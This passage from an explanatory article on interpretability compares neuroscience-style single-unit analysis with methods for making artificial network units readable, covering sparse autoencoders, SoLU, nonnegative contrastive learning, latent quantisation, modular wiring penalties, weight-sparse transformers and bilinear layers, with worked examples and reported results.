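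Many neurons recorded in the entorhinal cortex seem to respond to mixtures of position, heading and speed. The simulation can't show how many of them really respond to only one variable, and its creators expect that many are truly mixed. It does show that correcting for correlations works only for variables that researchers have measured. Interpretability researchers have the same problem with language models, because they choose which features to label and text is full of correlations. They can also make the opposite mistake, because a unit that responds to both brightness and loudness seems to respond only to brightness if every test takes place in silence.

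### Checks and causal tests

Before interpreting single units, a researcher should check that the units matter more than other directions in activation space. One way to do this is to compare them with random rotations, as De Varda and colleagues did. If the rotated axes match the proposed variables as well as the units do, the tuning of individual units isn't evidence about the algorithm. The training penalties are also worth checking because they affect how closely representation follows function.

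Single-unit responses can distinguish between candidate algorithms only if those algorithms predict different responses. In the XOR task with a hint, units that respond only to the hint imply one algorithm, and units that each respond to one data point imply another. If two algorithms predict the same tuning, more recordings under the same conditions won't distinguish them, but unfamiliar inputs might, as they did for Tolmachev and Engel's networks.

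Even a perfectly tuned unit may have no effect on a network's output. Braun and colleagues added units with arbitrary input weights and no outgoing weights to a ReLU network. Such a unit could track a variable exactly, but removing it would not change the output. They also duplicated a unit and halved the outgoing weights of both copies, which again left the output unchanged. Removing one copy then understates what the pair contributes. Whittington and Dorrell accept that finding an artificial network's algorithm requires controlled tasks, ablations and other causal manipulations.

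The right intervention depends on how a unit encodes its variable. In a nonnegative code with a baseline, a silent unit still represents a value. If a unit has activity e₁ + 1, and e₁ ranges from −1 to 1, setting the unit to zero signals e₁ = −1 to the rest of the network. Setting it to its average of 1 comes closer to removing the information about e₁.

In a rotated code, removing a single unit does not isolate the contribution of a single variable. The earlier network, for example, computes 2p + q from brightness p and loudness q, using two units with activities (p − q)/√2 and (p + q)/√2. Silencing the first unit changes the output to 3(p + q)/2, which still depends on both variables. To remove brightness, the researcher has to subtract p/√2 from the activity of both units, which leaves an output of q.

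Replacing a value is more informative than removing it. A researcher can run the network with the light off, record the part of the activity that encodes brightness, and insert it into a run with the light on. If the network computes 2p + q, the output should fall by exactly 2, whatever the loudness. An algorithm inferred from tuning curves should yield a prediction like this for each intermediate step.

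## Building the constraints into artificial networks

Researchers can try to make a network's units meaningful instead of checking whether they happen to be meaningful after training. One approach is to leave the network unchanged and translate its activities into a second, constrained code. This preserves the network's performance, but the code partly reflects the tool used to translate it. The other approach is to constrain the network itself during training. This can make its units or connections easier to interpret, but it may reduce performance or take more computation, and the network may solve its task differently than it would without the constraints.

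### Sparse autoencoders

The main translation tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce the activities of one layer of a larger network. It works as follows:

1. The input x is the list of the layer's activities for one token.
2. The encoder computes a weighted sum of x for each of its own units, which usually outnumber the layer's units many times over.
3. A ReLU sets negative sums to zero, which gives the code f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e).
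4. The decoder adds up one fixed direction per active unit, scaled by that unit's activity, to give the reconstruction x′ = W_d f + b_d.

In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ_j f_j.

The second term is the sparsity penalty. The decoder's directions have a fixed length, so training cannot lower the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the directions to compensate. After training, researchers look at the passages of text that activate each unit and try to describe what they have in common.

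In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method to extract more than 4,000 features, many of them interpretable, from a layer of 512 units in a one-layer transformer. There were separate features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Other researchers have since applied the method to much larger language models, using autoencoders with millions of units.

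In the earlier example of superposition, a network stores two features as h = x₁ − x₂. To recover them, the autoencoder needs two units, one with decoder direction +1 and the other with −1. A stored value of 0.8 activates the first unit and −0.6 activates the second, so a single signed number becomes two nonnegative ones. If both features are active, at 0.8 and 0.6, the stored value is 0.2, and the autoencoder finds only a weak first feature because the network has already lost the two original values.

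The method resembles the energy argument closely. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, the network minimises

⟨‖z‖²⟩ + λ(‖W_out‖² + ‖W_in‖²),

with z nonnegative and the reconstruction exact. The two objectives compare as follows:

| | Energy objective | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| What the code represents | Source variables | Another network's activities |
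| Lowest activity | Zero | Zero |
| Penalty on activity | Sum of squares | Plain sum |
| Control on weights | Penalty on squared weights | Decoder directions of fixed length |
| Reconstruction | Exact | Approximate |

The most important difference, shown in the first row, is that the energy objective is a hypothesis about why a brain's neurons have the tuning they do, whereas the sparse autoencoder imposes similar constraints on a code that the larger network never uses. Clean features in the autoencoder are therefore not evidence that the larger network is nonnegative, efficient or modular. The sparsity penalty also suits features that are usually absent, since sparsity alone did not separate the evenly spread variables in Whittington and colleagues' tests.

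### What the penalty distorts

The sparsity penalty shrinks feature activities even when the autoencoder has the right directions. For a single feature with a stored value h, the best activity f minimises (h − f)² + λf, which gives f = h − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of size 0.8 appears as 0.7, and features smaller than 0.1 are set to zero.

The penalty can also merge features. Suppose that a network represents "animal" and "dog" in perpendicular directions of length 1, and that text about a dog activates both. Two separate units would each have an activity of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single unit pointing halfway between the directions needs an activity of only √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The autoencoder therefore tends to give dogs a unit that carries both features, and its "animal" unit stays silent for dogs. Interpretability researchers call this feature absorption. It works only because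 no dog is not an animal, so, as in the range theorem, a missing combination favours mixing. (A penalty on squared activity would be 2 for either code.)

Using the features to trace an algorithm raises other problems. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out that each feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own activation function, so circuits built from features can become too large to analyse. Their alternative, the transcoder, learns to imitate a whole MLP layer using a wider layer in which few units are active. The resulting circuit is simpler, but it replaces the network's own computation with an approximation. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) also raises concerns that the features depend on the data used to find them and may not behave as expected on unfamiliar data.

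To score an autoencoder's features automatically, researchers have a language model describe each feature and then test the description. A high average score does not guarantee that the autoencoder has recovered anything the network computes with, so researchers need to run the same procedure on a network with random weights for comparison. Neuroscientists face the same problem with a related tool that Ba and colleagues built for brain recordings. The tool models a neuron's activity as a few typical responses that occur at particular times and strengths. It separated the responses of dopamine neurons into value and salience, but a person still has to label the components, and Ba and colleagues ask whether they are the true ones.

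In 2026, sparse autoencoders are still a popular way to find candidate features, but determining whether a feature plays a part in the network's algorithm requires interventions.

### Constraining the units

Researchers who constrain the network itself no longer need a translation, because they can read the units directly. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) replaced the activation function of a transformer's MLP layers with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU. It multiplies each unit's summed input by its share of a softmax, which compares it with the inputs of all the other units in the layer:

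SoLU(x)_i = x_i · exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j).

If four units have inputs of 4, 1, 1 and 1, their activities are 3.48, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. If all four inputs are 4, each activity is only 1. The function therefore rewards a network for putting a feature in one unit instead of spreading it over many. It makes units compete but, unlike a nonnegativity constraint, still allows negative activities.

SoLU alone reduced performance considerably, so Elhage and colleagues added an extra LayerNorm after it. People then inspected units briefly, without knowing which kind of model they came from, and judged whether each responded to something they could describe. With SoLU and the extra LayerNorm, a significantly larger share of units did, with little or no loss of performance. But Elhage and colleagues also found signs that SoLU made some features more interpretable by hiding others, which became even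 harder to interpret. The extra LayerNorm could make this possible. A feature spread over many units produces only small activities, but LayerNorm rescales a layer's activities and can enlarge them again when no unit is strongly active. Someone who inspects only a unit's strongest responses would not notice these small activities, so a count of interpretable units would miss the feature.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, came closer to the biological constraint. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give two altered versions of the same image similar outputs, and different images dissimilar ones. The loss depends only on dot products between outputs, so it has rotational symmetry. Wang and colleagues broke this symmetry by adding a ReLU to the output. They prove that the best solution is then unique, apart from the order and scale of the units,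 if every underlying category has at least one image that belongs to it alone. (The two place cells with separate fields were fixed for the same reason.)

The loss pushes the dot product of the outputs for two unrelated images towards zero. Because the outputs are nonnegative, the product can reach zero only if the two images share no active units. About 90 per cent of the outputs were zero for any one image, even though the loss has no explicit energy penalty. Wang and colleagues measured how much information about the image each output carries that the others do not. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, this score rose from 0.88 to 7.43 for the highest-ranked output. The average over all outputs rose only from 0.47 to 0.48, so the gain was limited to some of them.

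Keeping only some of the 2,048 outputs shows the difference more concretely. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier that reads them:

| Outputs kept | Ordinary network | Nonnegative network |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 | 66.8% | 68.9% |
| 512 at random | 66.2% | 64.3% |
| 512 most active | 66.5% | 68.9% |

The choice of which outputs to keep matters a good deal in the nonnegative network but hardly at all in the ordinary one, as one would expect if the ordinary network spreads information over all its outputs. The constraint didn't reduce accuracy in any of the standard tests, and after further training on labelled images, accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose from 77.3 to 79.2 per cent. However, it did waste some capacity, as 86 of 512 outputs in one network never became active.

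The nonnegative code probably differs from the ordinary one by more than a rotation, because a rotation would preserve any negative dot products, and nonnegative outputs cannot have them. The constraint can therefore change which images the network treats as similar, as well as which unit represents what. Wang and colleagues did not examine how either network computes its outputs.

### A few allowed values

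Hsu and colleagues' latent quantisation rounds each latent unit's activity to the nearest of a few learned values, ten in these tests. Rounding has no useful gradient, so during training the error signal passes through this step as if no rounding had happened. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* calls the method the natural machine-learning analogue of the biological constraints, because it also gives individual units a special role and limits how much of the activity space the network can use.

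Hsu and colleagues compared it with other autoencoders on four sets of images with known source variables, including photographs of a real robot. One rival was Whittington and colleagues' autoencoder with nonnegative, energy-efficient units. The scores for modularity, averaged over several random starts, were:

| Images | Plain | β-VAE | Nonnegative and efficient | Quantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
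| Shapes3D | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| MPI3D (robot) | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Falcor3D | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

The biological constraints improved on the plain autoencoder every time, but they did not reliably beat the β-VAE, although they generally had in Whittington and colleagues' tests on Shapes3D. Those tests used a different score and different networks, so the ranking evidently depends on such choices. Quantisation scored 0.76 on average with the strong weight penalty and 0.63 without it.

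Hsu and colleagues included only autoencoders that reproduced their inputs almost perfectly, so the better scores did not come from worse images. On the robot photographs, however, a linear readout recovered the source variables less well from the quantised code than from the plain one (0.63 against 0.72). The benchmarks also suit the method, because their source variables take a limited number of values, as the latent units do. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they don't understand why the method works so well. The scores measure what the latent units represent, so they don't show whether the layers on either side compute it in a new way.

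### Charging for distance

Other researchers constrain the connections. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) introduced brain-inspired modular training, which gives every unit a position and adds the biological wiring cost described earlier to the loss. Gradient descent can leave a unit far from the units it connects to, so about every 200 steps the method also swaps units within a layer if this shortens the wiring.

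The penalty also removes connections, whereas a swap changes only the layout. When one output depended on two of four inputs and another output on the other two, the network split into two visibly separate parts. Liu and colleagues judged interpretability mostly by eye, from drawings of the connections. Accuracy fell from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent on handwritten digits and stayed at 100 per cent on modular addition. On two of the three formula-fitting tasks, the error grew about eightfold and elevenfold but remained small.

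The network trained on addition modulo 59 had three separate modules. The numbers lay on circles in two of them and on a bow-tie shape in the third. In ordinary networks, researchers have to rotate the activities to see such circles, but here the circles lined up with individual units. Removing any one module cut accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent.

Liu and colleagues interpret this as something like majority voting for error correction. The result fits that idea poorly, because a vote among three mostly correct modules should still work without one of them. It fits the account of modular addition given earlier, in which each circle narrows down the answer and only the combination identifies it. On that reading, the wiring penalty made a familiar algorithm easier to see. Changing the initial weights by about a millionth noticeably altered the arrangement of connections,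 though it remained tree-like.

Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the method independently on networks that recognise digits. An automated search looked for the units responsible for detecting circles or straight lines, and the score measured how far the resulting circuit's outputs differed from the target outputs, so lower is better:

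| Training | Circles | Straight lines | Share of connections absent, circle circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 86.4% |
| Penalty on weights only | 2.34 | 1.38 | 95.5% |
| Wiring cost and swaps | 1.27 | 1.33 | 98.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary penalty on the size of weights. The wiring cost and swapping helped with circles, but for straight lines the difference was well within the margin of error. The search was less than 2 per cent faster with them than without them, and swapping raised the memory needed for training by about half. Both studies used small networks, so they don't show whether the method would help with a language model.

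### Removing most of the weights

In the largest test of such constraints, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. The sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in 1,000. The researchers also allowed only a quarter of the activities at each point to be nonzero, but they chose these by absolute size, so negative activities remained.

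To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do it with every other unit fixed at its average activity. The resulting circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit's units badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

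The circuit that closes quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One early unit is active after either kind of opening mark, and another is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one. Near the end of the string, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value, which determines whether the closing mark is single or double. Sparse connections, rather than nonnegativity, made this circuit readable, since the second unit takes negative values.

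Another circuit determines whether to close one bracket or two at the end of a list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. In a simplified version, a flat list has one opening bracket, a nested list has two, and the threshold is 0.15. With 10 tokens of text, the averages are 0.1 and 0.2, and the circuit closes the right number of brackets. With 20 tokens, the average for the nested list falls to 0.1, and the circuit wrongly closes only one. The researchers confirmed that the whole model has this weakness. They also caused the opposite error by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list.

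Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply full tables of numbers and run only slightly faster when zeros are scattered through them. For a fixed model size, fewer nonzero weights meant simpler circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both simplicity and predictions, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They spent about a day of researcher time on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. In harder tasks, concepts remained spread over several units.

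*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up from July 2026, tested whether single weights have describable roles in one of OpenAI's sparse models, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense model Pythia-70m. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed, far more than in the dense ones. This supports the claim that sparsity makes connections readable in more than one dataset, though not yet at a larger scale.

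### Readable weights without readable units

Bilinear layers make weights easier to analyse without making any unit meaningful. They are the gated units of current language models with the activation function removed, so each unit simply multiplies two weighted sums of its input:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx),

where ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. Any output of such a layer is a sum of products of pairs of inputs, which a symmetric table B can summarise as xᵀBx. The eigenvectors q_k of B and their eigenvalues λ_k then split the output into separate parts:

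xᵀBx = Σ_k λ_k (q_k · x)².

If the output is x₁x₂, for example, the decomposition gives (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4. The x₁ + x₂ direction raises the output, and the x₁ − x₂ direction lowers it. An analyst can find both directions from the weights alone, and the directions don't have to match individual units.

In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) found that a few interpretable directions accounted for much of the structure in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. They describe bilinear layers as performing competitively with standard ones. *Weight-based Decomposition* reports that weight decay and noise during training made the directions look more interpretable, so penalties on weights can help interpretability even when individual units have no special role.

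But changing the activation function can also change the algorithm. With inputs of 1 or −1, the product x₁x₂ equals the XOR answer used earlier, so one bilinear unit can compute what a ReLU network needed four units to compute. Even a correct and complete explanation of the bilinear network wouldn't describe the ReLU network.

### From constrained networks to ordinary ones

Sparsity can have the same effect. In the XOR task with a hint, the solution that relies on the hint has four nonzero weights, while the solution with one unit for each data point has 16. When the hint's size is 0.5, a penalty on squared weights favours the 16-weight solution. A network limited to four nonzero weights can solve the task only by using the hint. This network is easier to understand, and it gives a different answer from the 16-weight solution when the hint is wrong.

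Gao and colleagues looked for evidence that their sparse models resemble dense ones. Long lists that misled the sparse model also misled dense models of similar ability. This confirmed a prediction about networks that the researchers had not constrained, and it suggests that dense models also use some kind of average. It doesn't show that they compute the average with the same circuit, since any method that dilutes the signal over a longer text would fail in the same way.

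They also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activities between the two before every attention and MLP step. The training was designed so that a computation could start in one model and finish in the other. They then changed the quotation-mark unit in the sparse model from "double" to "single" and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect.

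The bridges show that the sparse model's units can control information in the dense model. They are weaker evidence about the steps that produce and use this information, because training had already pushed the two models to correspond. A stricter test would change several intermediate values in turn, including combinations that the bridges weren't trained on, and check whether the dense model's output changes each time as the sparse circuit predicts.
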